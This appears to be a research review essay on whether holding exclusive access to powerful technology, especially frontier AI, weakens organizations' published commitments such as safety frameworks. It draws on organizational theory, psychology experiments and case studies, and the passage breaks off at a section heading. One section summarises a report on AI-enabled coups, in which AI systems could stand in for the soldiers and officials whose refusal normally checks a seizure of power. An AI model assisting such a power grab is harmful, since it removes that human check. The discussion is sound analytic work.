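# Does Exclusive Access to Powerful Technology Change an Organization's Stated Values? The Evidence

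## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Organizations use charters, mission statements, policies and pledges to tell the public what they are for and what they will and will not do, and outsiders judge them by these statements. Occasionally, an organization has a powerful technology that nobody else has, as the United States did with the atomic bomb until 1949. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of this situation, and several published promises about dangerous systems before anyone had built one. The question is whether having such a technology changes how an organization words, interprets and keeps its promises.

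There are three competing views of how exclusive access affects stated values. One is that the advantage itself weakens an organization's commitments, because an organization that nobody can match has less to fear from breaking its word. Another is that organizations drop promises they would otherwise keep when competitors are close behind and they need money to stay ahead. A third is that stated values depend on the audiences an organization has to please and the factions inside it, so the technology matters little. The first two views differ in what we should observe when an organization's lead widens, since its promises should weaken under the first view but come under less pressure under the second.

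### Exclusive access, a lead and market dominance

Exclusive access means holding a capability that no rival has or can soon get. It is rare. In *Power*, a chapter on antitrust law, Hylton (2009) sets aside the economist's definition of a monopoly as a sole producer because the American economy has so few sole producers. Courts ask instead whether a firm can control prices or exclude competition. The U.S. Department of Justice adds in its account of the case law that this power generally has to be durable.

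That legal idea is close to market dominance, where a firm has rivals but they cannot constrain it. Dominance has no sharp threshold. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, a law firm's briefing on rules from September 2026, the Commission considers dominance possible but generally unlikely below a 40 percent market share. A lead is weaker in another way, because rivals are some months or years behind and everybody knows they are catching up.

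These positions probably have different effects. A leader has an obvious temptation to stop disclosing, because every disclosure can help a competitor catch up. A dominant firm whose customers cannot easily leave has less to fear from disclosure, and its income is fairly safe, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for any change it makes to its promises. The sole holder of a technology is harder to judge than either, because outsiders cannot point to another organization that has the same technology and has kept its promises better. Duration also matters, since a six-month lead can end before an organization has revised its policies even once.

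An organization with exclusive access also decides who else gets access. Anthropic, an AI company, gave selected organizations early access to a model that was much better at hacking so they could strengthen their defences. A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, called this a useful precedent but objected that it left a few private actors to decide who gets to prepare.

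### Stated values, commitments and conduct

*Anchors Aweigh*, an article by Grimes, Williams and Zhao on organizations that stray from their missions, quotes a definition of values as "ideals about what is worth having, doing, and being". Outsiders can't inspect these ideals, but they can see an organization's stated values, meaning what it publicly says it is for. Grimes and colleagues argue that people come to judge the organization's later actions by such claims. One of their examples is the airline JetBlue, which described its mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel" and then acquired a reputation for mistreating passengers.

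JetBlue's slogan is a stated value but not a commitment. A commitment is specific enough that an outsider can tell whether the organization kept it, such as a promise to refund every passenger after a three-hour delay. Political scientists apply much the same test to election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that went on to govern alone kept the largest share. But most election pledges are promises to change something, so power helps a party keep them. The promises at issue with a powerful technology are often promises to hold back or to share, and power makes those easier to break while doing much less to help anyone keep them.

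Two more terms describe movement. Reinterpretation means keeping the words of a commitment while changing what they are taken to require. Mission drift is a gradual move of an organization's actions or aims away from its stated purpose. (Grimes and colleagues use the term for outsiders' perception of such a gap. The difference matters, because a gap can exist for years before outsiders perceive it, and they can also perceive one that is not there.)

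Conduct is what the organization does. Texts are an unreliable guide to it, because a company may do more or less than it has publicly promised.

### Frontier AI models and safety frameworks

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Only a handful of companies build them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists five as leading in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

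A safety framework is such a company's published policy on catastrophic risk. It lists dangerous capabilities and commits the company to test for them and to take specified steps if a test finds one. A typical clause would bar the company from releasing a model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework.

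The first frontier AI safety policies appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by the time of the survey. The text they signed at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) also commits them to keep reviewing their internal governance and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

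The law now addresses part of this. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision*, a study of how companies amend these documents, that the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

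Frameworks are unusually good material for studying stated values because they carry dates and version numbers, and some of their clauses are real commitments, though many are not. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18 percent. They also complained that vague wording often makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

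### One pledge, five outcomes

Suppose a laboratory pledges, "We will share our findings openly," and then makes a discovery that puts it well ahead of everyone else. Five things can happen to the pledge.

| Outcome | What the laboratory does | Words | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | Changes the pledge to "we will share our findings where it is safe", and publishes less | Looser | Looser |
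| Reread | Decides that "openly" means "with approved partners" | Same | Looser |
| Quietly unperformed | Stops publishing and offers no new reading | Same | Looser |
| Kept | Goes on publishing, now at a real cost | Same | Same |
| Tightened | Adds "within ninety days, failed experiments included", and does it | Stricter | Stricter |

When a laboratory pledges to publish its research and a paper never appears, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory has reinterpreted the pledge or just not kept it. The difference is whether anyone inside would defend not publishing as consistent with the pledge.

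Close reading of the text catches only some of this. Zhu traced each commitment in a framework to its counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and which commitments were new. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, or the strength of the obligation (such as from "must" to "may"). If the company's own account of the revision did not identify a material change, Zhu called the revision silent, without implying anything about motive. This careful method can find rewriting and tightening, but when a commitment's wording stays the same, it can't show whether the company has kept the commitment, reinterpreted it or failed to carry it out.

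The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen name these differences in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Displacement is the replacement of old rules by new ones. In conversion, which is rereading, the rules stay formally the same while people exploit their ambiguities to enact them differently. Layering is the addition of new rules on top of old ones, and it complicates the last row of the table because an added clause need not be a stricter one. If the laboratory leaves its pledge intact and adds a sentence requiring a security review before any publication, it has layered a restriction onto a promise of openness.

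Their remaining category, drift, does not fit neatly into any of the five rows. Drift occurs when nobody updates the rules as the world around them changes. The laboratory might publish exactly the kind of paper it always did, even though only its own machine can now reproduce the results. It would still be keeping the letter of its pledge, but the pledge would no longer have the same effect.

Mahoney and Thelen also predict that where nobody is strong enough to block a change, people who want one will reinterpret a rule that leaves room for discretion and replace a rule that does not. An organization with vague promises can therefore reinterpret them without the public rewrite that precise promises would require, so counting rewrites would make the vaguest organizations look the most faithful.

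### Other things that could explain a change

Organizations that gain an advantage usually change in other ways at the same time. In the year it made its discovery, the laboratory may also have taken a large investment, doubled its staff and received a visit from security officials. Any of these could explain why it stopped publishing.

Competition is one possible cause of secrecy. A laboratory that sees rivals catching up may share less of its work to protect its position, when it would have stayed open without them. The need for money is another, because organizations tend to adapt to whoever controls the resources they need, and an investor who wants patents will not want the laboratory to publish preprints. Governments can also demand secrecy directly.

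Growth and new staff change an organization's values more slowly. The people who wrote the pledge become a minority among newcomers who never cared much about it. Mahoney and Thelen mention the YMCA, which gradually moved from a primarily religious mission to a broader community one after new elites came to power inside it. Old staff can also disagree. Grimes and colleagues cite the Ford Motor Company, where engineers kept developing innovations that the company, under the influence of its finance group, declined to adopt.

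An organization may also change its stated values because it has honestly learned that an old rule was wrong. It might find, for example, that publishing everything helped criminals more than scientists. Outsiders will find this very hard to tell from backsliding. Stelling and colleagues saw two companies revise their frameworks during their study, and concluded that observers cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and reasons. A published reason helps, but an organization that is backsliding can write one too. It would be better evidence of learning if the organization had tightened some rules in response to experience while loosening others.

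Some of these explanations are alternatives to the advantage as a cause, while others may be ways the advantage causes change. If an investor's money produced both the discovery and the secrecy, the money is a confounder and the discovery did not cause the secrecy. But if the officials came because of the discovery, the advantage did cause the change, through the officials, and subtracting "government pressure" would hide part of the advantage's effect.

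### Four tests

Nobody can run an experiment that gives an exclusive technology to one laboratory and withholds it from an identical one. Epidemiologists studying smoking faced a similar problem, and one of them, Austin Bradford Hill, proposed a set of considerations for judging whether one thing causes another. He did not mean them as a checklist. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) reviews them in the light of later theory. Three of Hill's considerations apply fairly well to organizations, and a fourth test comes from the later theory.

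*Did the change follow the advantage or precede it?* If the laboratory stopped publishing two years before its discovery, the discovery probably didn't cause the change, unless the staff saw it coming and went quiet in advance. A change that came after the discovery doesn't prove that the laboratory's values changed, either. Thomson and colleagues suggest that parties with no experience of government may make promises that are difficult to fulfil because they don't expect to have to fulfil them. Similarly, a laboratory with nothing worth stealing risks little by pledging openness. If it drops the pledge after it succeeds, its values may be the same as before, but it now has more to lose by being open.

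*Was the change larger where the advantage was larger?* Hill gave weight to the fact that lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Shimonovich and colleagues give this type of evidence less weight, because a confounder can easily produce the same gradient. Investors could be such a confounder here, since the laboratories with the biggest leads probably have the biggest investors too.

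*Did the change reverse when the advantage ended?* Hill thought the strongest support for a causal claim might come from removing the suspected cause and seeing whether the effect declines, as when people give up smoking and then fall ill less often. For organizations, this test is informative mainly when the change does reverse. If the laboratory resumes publishing once its rivals catch up, growth or new staff can't easily explain it, since the laboratory is still larger and the new staff are still there. If competition were the cause, we would expect more secrecy as the gap closes. If the laboratory stays silent, the advantage may still have been the original cause, because secrecy rules and habits can persist after the reason for them is gone.

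*Did similar organizations without the advantage change too?* This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the other laboratories would have behaved the same way if they had made the discovery. Even a rough comparison can be useful, though. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so. None of the six is among the five they count as leaders, so being ahead can't explain why those companies didn't publish. The comparison can also mislead, because organizations watch each other. Under several frameworks, companies measure risk against what competitors do. If a leader loosens its rules and the followers copy it, the lead will appear to have made no difference.

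### Why the evidence is thin

True monopolies on a powerful technology are rare, and each has its own circumstances, such as a war, a regulator or a founder. AI companies add only a few more cases. Of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection, seven had published at least two labelled versions of a framework, the minimum needed to see any change. Zhu also had no comparable documents from other industries, so could not tell whether AI companies leave an unusual share of their changes unannounced.

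Readers can compare a rewritten pledge with the original. If an organization keeps the wording but interprets it differently, the change leaves, at best, a legal memo or the minutes of a meeting. Most of these records are secret, and governments can keep theirs classified for decades. Historians may therefore know more about how officials interpreted a promise in 1946 than anyone outside an AI company knows about how its managers interpreted one this year.

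The hardest problem is that organizations do not gain their advantages at random. A laboratory that pulls ahead may have been richer, more ambitious or more secretive than the others from the start, so its stated values may differ from theirs for those reasons. Comparing the laboratory with its own past avoids this problem, but it was also smaller and poorer then. If it was already withholding its best results before it gained the advantage, its secrecy may be part of the reason it got ahead.

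## The view that advantage loosens commitments

Robert Michels, a sociologist and former active socialist, asked in *Political Parties* (1911) why a few leaders came to control parties devoted to democracy. He concentrated on the German Social Democrats, who ought to have been the hardest case for his theory. He argued that hundreds of thousands of members can't settle everything at meetings, so a large party hires officials, who become experts in its finances, its newspapers and its parliamentary business. Members then can't easily replace these officials, and most don't want to. After years in office, the leaders see their posts as theirs by right and criticism of themselves as an attack on the party. The party keeps democracy in its programme, but nobody can make the leaders practise it. Michels expected this in any large organization and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

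The leaders Michels described had an advantage over their own members. The view that exclusive access loosens commitments extends his reasoning to an organization that has an advantage over everyone else.

### How the argument works

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test each new AI system before anyone uses it, and then builds a system that no rival can match. The company now risks less by breaking its promise. Customers who object can no longer buy a comparable system elsewhere, employees can no longer leave to do similar work for a competitor, and a government that wants the system has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

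The company's leaders still need a reason to break the promise. They probably trust their own judgment, which their success seems to confirm, so they may conclude that the promise was meant to restrain careless developers and that they can safely skip the outside test. American intelligence agencies reasoned similarly under their "nobody but us" rule, keeping a security flaw secret if they believed only they could exploit it. The company's leaders can also reinterpret the promise instead of repudiating it, deciding that "use" means use by customers. The company can then run the system internally without an outside test, and its leaders can sincerely deny that they broke their word.

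The argument is appealing largely because it doesn't require anybody to be dishonest. Its weak point is the claim about punishment, because rivals are only one source of discipline. Courts can fine a company even if no competing product exists, and a company that is visibly alone in the lead may attract more attention from legislators than it did as one of five.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more extreme version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI systems could do the work instead. One of the main risk factors they name is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A coup is far more extreme than a broken pledge, but both can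 depend on other people's cooperation. A chief executive who wants to skip a promised test needs engineers to go along with it, and will need fewer of them if AI systems do the engineering. This is a forecast, not evidence that any company has behaved this way.

### Experiments on power and hypocrisy

Psychologists have tested part of the argument by making some people feel more powerful than others. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reports five experiments on whether power makes people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves.

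In Experiment 1, 61 Dutch students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. Half of them then rolled dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they would get, and reported the result themselves. The other half judged whether it is acceptable to over-report travel expenses. Among the students who rolled dice, those who had recalled having power claimed more tickets (p = .04). Among the students who judged, those who had recalled having power were somewhat more disapproving of padded expenses (p = .08). The combined effect was medium to large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared = .12). But because different students did the two tasks, and the tasks involved different temptations, the experiment did not show anyone breaking a rule they had stated themselves.

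In the next three experiments, with 172 students, some students rated how acceptable it would be to commit an offence themselves, and others rated how acceptable it would be for someone else to commit it. On a nine-point scale, students who had recalled having power rated their own tax evasion 7.6 and other people's 6.6. Students who had recalled lacking power were harder on themselves, rating their own evasion 6.8 and other people's 7.7. Lammers and colleagues found much the same pattern for keeping a stolen bicycle, after a word puzzle that brought power to mind. For speeding, after a role-play with prime ministers and civil servants, only the powerful group showed a gap between the two ratings. The speeding and bicycle experiments each had only about ten people per condition.

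Experiment 5 is the most suggestive for organizations. In it, 105 students recalled having or lacking power, and half of them were told to choose an occasion when they felt they did not deserve their position. Students who recalled deserved power rated keeping the bicycle at 6.9 for themselves and 5.1 for others (p = .06). Among students who recalled undeserved power, the gap reversed, to 3.9 for themselves and 6.0 for others (p = .01). Lammers and colleagues concluded that power produces hypocrisy when people feel entitled to it. People at a company that pulled ahead through its own research will normally feel that they earned the lead, so on this account the company should be more at risk of hypocrisy than one that owes its position to luck or a government's favour. The evidence for this inference is thin, because the experiment had roughly thirteen students per condition.

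### How far to trust these results

Diederik Stapel, one of the paper's three authors, was later found to have invented data on a large scale. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), three committees of inquiry established fraud in 55 of his publications. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the committees, wrote that they had examined 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in another ten. When the journal *Psychological Science* withdrew two of Stapel's other papers, it stated in *Retraction of “The Secret Life of Emotions”* that the Levelt Committee had cleared the 2010 hypocrisy paper and found no evidence of fraudulent data or practices. There is therefore no particular reason to think that anyone made up the numbers, but an experiment with ten people per condition is still weak evidence.

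Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) reran part of the 2010 study in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They had 100 Americans recall having or lacking power, then asked them the speeding question from 2010. Recalling power made no significant difference overall (p = .28), but it made speeding seem more acceptable to people who found the memory easy to retrieve and tended to do the opposite for people who found it hard. The researchers had predicted this pattern and found a similar one for disobedience. However, they asked how easy the memory was to retrieve only after the speeding question. They also didn't ask about other people's speeding, so they tested only the part of the claim about leniency towards oneself.

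Evidence from related studies is not encouraging either. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*, records a failed attempt to reproduce the 2007 study from which the 2010 paper took its measure of hypocrisy. That attempt, *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, was large, with 610 people in the direct replication, but it tested leniency towards one's own group, not the effect of power. The catalogue lists a mixed result for *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, another paper by Lammers and Stapel.

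People asked to remember feeling powerful may also guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) compared this memory task, in about 1,630 participants, with a task in which some participants really decided how many lottery tickets strangers would get. When offered a small bonus for identifying the hypothesis, 39 percent of people who had done the memory task got it right, against about 20 percent of those who had done the ticket task. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but had no significant effect on the risks they took with real money. The study was about risk, not ethics, but its findings may still be relevant because four of the five hypocrisy experiments measured only what people said.

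Psychologists disagree about how much this matters. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested 2,254 people, gave some of them explicit hints about the researchers' hypothesis, and found no sign that the hints changed their behaviour. If that holds generally, correct guesses about a study's purpose may distort results less than Khademi and colleagues fear. But that would not explain why the effect of power disappeared once money was involved.

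### Giving leaders real power over money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided the memory task altogether. In two experiments at a Swiss business school, they made some students leaders, who divided real money between themselves and followers who had no say. They also wrote down what they expected power to do. A leader's satisfaction is

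U = L + lx − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

where L is the leader's starting money, x is how far the leader goes in his or her own favour, l is the gain from each step, and n is the furthest point that other people accept. Each step beyond n causes discomfort c(p), which falls as the leader's power p rises. A leader therefore breaks the norm when l is greater than c(p). In this model, power loosens a commitment even if nobody was ever going to punish the breach, because breaking it bothers the leader less.

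In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made one decision. If a leader chose the selfish option, the leader gained 50 extra points and the followers lost 60 between them. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 extra points while their followers lost 180. Leaders with one follower and three options acted selfishly 39 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for leaders with three followers and four options.

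The second experiment bears more directly on broken promises because the participants stated a norm beforehand. Before anyone knew who would lead, they all said what a responsible leader should choose, and only 3 percent named the selfish option. The experimenters announced this result to everyone. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, and 72 of them gained power, with two extra followers after the fifth decision and the more lucrative option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in advance, 47 percent of those without extra power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. Leaders with an honest personality were less selfish at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

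That's a large difference in conduct, not just in opinion, and because leaders were randomly assigned, their characters can't explain it. But more than half of the leaders without extra power broke their word too, and it isn't obvious that power corrupted the others. The estimated chance that a leader in the high-power group would choose selfishly in every round of a stage was 20 percent at first, 25 percent after the extra followers arrived, and 39 percent once the lucrative option appeared. If breaking one's word causes a fixed amount of discomfort, a prize three times as large could explain most of that rise even if no one's conscience changed.

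In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the first experiment's design with 149 leaders at another European university. The percentages below are the shares of leaders who took a selfish option. They are model estimates for the original experiment and simple counts for the repeat.

| Leader's position | Original experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
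| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the repeat, having more people under one's control made no difference to selfishness. The lucrative fourth option did, but that effect was no longer significant when Giurge and colleagues included fourteen leaders they had originally excluded because their sessions were too small to keep them anonymous. So the part of the original finding that held up best has the least to do with power over others, since a bigger temptation would probably sway people without power too. It may still be relevant to exclusive access. An organization with a technology that no rival has can give up much more by keeping a promise of restraint, and its leaders may break the promise for that reason alone.

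Giurge and colleagues also measured how leaders reasoned about moral questions. After learning their role, but before dividing the money, the leaders considered three unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good. They scored 6.6 points lower, or about half a standard deviation, on a measure with an average of 39. This is the closest thing in these experiments to evidence that power changes how people interpret their obligations. However, these leaders didn't take more money than the others. Giurge and colleagues found signs that weaker moral reasoning led to selfish choices, but only in some versions of their analysis, and they call the evidence suggestive.

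A little more evidence suggests why leaders might trust themselves with exceptions. *Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) argues that feeling powerful makes right and wrong seem less ambiguous, and uses this to explain why managers vary in how severely they punish people. In a 1972 experiment by David Kipnis, 28 business students supervised workers. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* (2013), supervisors who could award raises or transfer people rated their workers lower than those who could only persuade. A leader who thinks little of subordinates is less likely to listen when they object to an exception. MacLellan's own small pilot study didn't find the same low opinion of workers, and its participants hardly used their powers.

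None of this evidence tests the claim that an advantage removes the people who could punish a breach. In both money experiments, leaders were anonymous and nobody could retaliate, whether a leader had one follower or three. If exclusive access weakens promises mainly by reducing the risk of punishment for breaking them, these experiments would not detect that effect.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

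Some researchers think that power mostly lets people act on values they already had. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) tested whether the effect depends on moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's idea of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more self-interest among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, accepts that power can change people as well as free them to express themselves, so differences between individuals may decide whether the result is good or bad.

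On this view, an organization that drops a promise after pulling ahead never valued the promise much. It kept the promise only while it had to, though its leaders may not have realized how little they valued it.

The Swiss results are evidence against the strongest version of this reply. If power only revealed character, honest leaders should have held out better as their power grew, and they didn't. Honesty isn't moral identity, though, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Bendahan and colleagues also found that power had more effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) similarly hypothesizes that gaining power should increase narcissism most in people who already have high testosterone. Power may well change some people and not others. If power reveals values, careful selection of leaders would protect a pledge, but if it changes them, a leader's record from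 before the advantage is a less reliable guide for outsiders deciding whether to rely on that pledge.

### From students to organizations

The leaders in the money experiments were mostly business students aged about 21 who decided alone and in private. An AI company that wants to drop a promise has to get the decision past a board, lawyers and staff, and some of those people will remember why the company made the promise. Employees can also leak the decision or resign over it. This should make organizations more likely than individuals to keep their commitments.

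But an organization can loosen a promise in ways that a student cannot. A company can rewrite its policy, whereas no student could amend the norm after the poll, and its lawyers can interpret the old policy to permit what the leaders want. Responsibility is also easier to spread in an organization. An engineer who runs an untested system can assume that the lawyers approved it, when they answered only a narrow question about wording. And if Michels was right about large organizations, a few people at the top make most decisions, so their individual psychology matters more than the organization chart suggests.

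The students also had a different kind of power, because they controlled other people's income. A company with an exclusive technology may control nobody directly and may still depend on investors for money and on a government for permission. Its advantage loosens its commitments only if that advantage makes the company less dependent on the people who care about them.

This view can be tested. If it is right, an organization's promises should weaken once it gains the advantage, while similar organizations without the advantage should mostly keep theirs. Sole holders of a technology should loosen their promises more than organizations with a six-month lead. Within one organization, promises backed by the risk of upsetting customers should weaken before promises that a court can enforce. When rivals catch up, the organization should become more careful again. Michels would have doubted this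 last prediction, since the leaders he described did not give up habits of command once they had them. If some organizations tighten their promises once they are ahead and others drop them, that would fit DeCelles and colleagues better than it fits Michels.

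## The view that rivals and the need for money change commitments

Suppose the company that promised outside testing of every new AI system has two rivals a few months behind it. Each test takes six weeks, and the rivals skip them. If the company keeps testing, it may lose its lead, then its customers, and then the investors it needs to pay for the next system. Its leaders may sincerely value the tests and still drop them. On this view, organizations give up their values when they are weak, so a secure advantage should protect those values.

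On this view, leaders' good character would not do much to protect a company's commitments. Companies that keep expensive promises will tend to grow more slowly than companies that don't, so after some years most of the survivors will be companies that weakened their promises, even if no leader changed their mind. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain a revision of its safety policy.

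People who hold this view usually argue that pressure makes organizations break promises, and assume that organizations will keep their promises once the pressure is gone. The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good, but the second does not follow from it, and the evidence for the second is poor.

### Resource dependence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed the best-known version of this idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their theory, resource dependence, holds that organizations adapt to the demands of whoever controls the money, permission or supplies they need. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) traces the theory's account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. In that account, A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and can't get elsewhere. Each can have power over the other, as when a government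 needs a company's technology and the company needs the government's permission to sell it.

An organization usually depends on several outside parties that want different things. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that managers spend much of their effort holding this coalition together, and that an organization will change its goals if it must to survive. They also expected power inside the organization to move towards the people best able to deal with outside demands. If a laboratory's most urgent problem is raising money, the staff who can raise it will gain influence over the rest of its work, including promises they did not help write.

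Exclusive access doesn't guarantee independence, because a company with no rivals can still be unable to replace its only chip supplier or its largest investor.

Wry and colleagues examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book up to 2011. Most mentioned it only in passing. Researchers who tested its predictions about mergers, alliances, company boards and the replacement of executives largely confirmed them. This is good evidence that organizations try to manage their dependence on others, but weaker evidence that they give up their values. A company might also buy a supplier to keep a promise that the supplier was making difficult.

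### How the Tennessee Valley Authority survived

The classic case, which predates the theory, is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress created it in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, generate electricity and develop a poor river basin in the American South. No other organization had authority to develop the whole river, but private electricity companies fought the TVA in court, and many local leaders distrusted a new federal agency. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the TVA in the early 1940s and described in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) what it gave up to survive.

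The TVA's leaders said they practised "grass-roots" democracy, by which they meant working through the valley's own institutions instead of giving orders from Washington. They handed much of the agricultural programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers already worked with farmers in every county. These colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. The arrangement gave the colleges control of a federal programme and the TVA influential friends in the region and in Congress. Selznick called this cooptation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its policymaking to avert a threat to itself.

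The TVA made policy concessions in return for this support. It had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, but the agricultural group opposed public ownership and the agency bought less, so private owners kept more of the valuable shoreline. It also sided with the colleges and the Farm Bureau against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. Black farmers and the colleges that served them got little from the programme. The TVA did keep its commitment to public electricity, which its new allies helped it defend.

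This was mostly reinterpretation. The TVA never renounced grass-roots democracy, but in agriculture "the people" came to mean the organizations that already spoke for the more prosperous farmers. The agency sacrificed the interests of tenant farmers, who could do very little to hurt it, while the Farm Bureau could do a lot. If that pattern is general, an organization under pressure will first give up its promises to those with the least power over it.

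Selznick studied a single case and could not observe what a more secure TVA would have done. The TVA may have conceded its agricultural programme partly because Harcourt Morgan, one of its first three directors, wanted to, and not only because the agency was weak. Morgan had been president of the University of Tennessee and believed in working through the colleges.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

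Economists have argued for centuries about whether competition makes people behave worse. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 45 online experiments on the question, chosen from designs by many research teams and run with 18,123 participants in total. Each experiment compared a group that was competing to a group that was not.

In one design, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores. They earned 10 pence for every correct answer they claimed, plus another 70 pence in the competitive version if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. The gap between claimed and actual scores measured cheating. In another design, participants did a tedious task with sliders. In the competitive version, the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

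When Huber and colleagues analysed every design in the same way, they found that competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competing participant would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competing one about 52 percent of the time. The half of the designs that the teams rated highest showed no clear average effect.

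The results also differed between designs. Competition clearly harmed behaviour in four of them and clearly improved it in one. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. By a rough calculation, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten such designs. The Swiss experiments on power used variations of a single design, so their results might not hold in others.

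If competition does harm by putting honest people at a disadvantage, its effect should be larger when cheating helps people win. Cheating could help people win in the puzzle design, but giving to charity after the slider task couldn't affect who won. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect of competition differed between these two types of design, although they had too few designs to rule out a difference.

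The participants in these experiments competed with strangers for small sums, and losing could not put them out of business, so their situation was unlike that of a company that may run out of money. The experiments are better evidence against the idea that competition reliably corrupts people than against the idea that it can force an organization to change its commitments.

### Inspectors who passed dirty cars

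Vehicle inspection in New York State comes closer to that situation. The state licenses private garages to test cars for excessive emissions and fixes the price of a test. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

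They counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one and found that cars were more likely to pass where more facilities were nearby. The figures below allow for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra facility nearby |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
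| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Facilities open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |

These numbers look small because 93 percent of cars pass anyway. Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor leads a facility to pass about one in every hundred cars that should fail.

Garages don't choose their locations at random, so areas with many garages might differ in other ways. But the pattern is hard to explain unless garages were cheating. The effect appeared in older cars, whose tests were easy for mechanics to manipulate, but not in newer ones. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Nor did competition raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than other drivers to switch garages when there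 were rivals nearby.

New garages, about 40 percent of which closed within a year, offer the best support for the view that weakness is to blame. Those with no rivals nearby were stricter than established garages, but new garages became lenient much faster as the number of rivals grew. Competition therefore affected the least secure garages most, apparently not because their owners were less honest to begin with.

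But rivals probably account for only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates, based on an older type of test, that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. One extra competitor adds about 1 percent. Garages that never had a neighbour within 0.2 miles were only slightly more likely than others to be among the strictest tenth in the state (10.9 percent against 9.1 percent). Some of those garages may not have been true monopolies, since they could have had a rival half a mile away.

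### When customers want the promise kept

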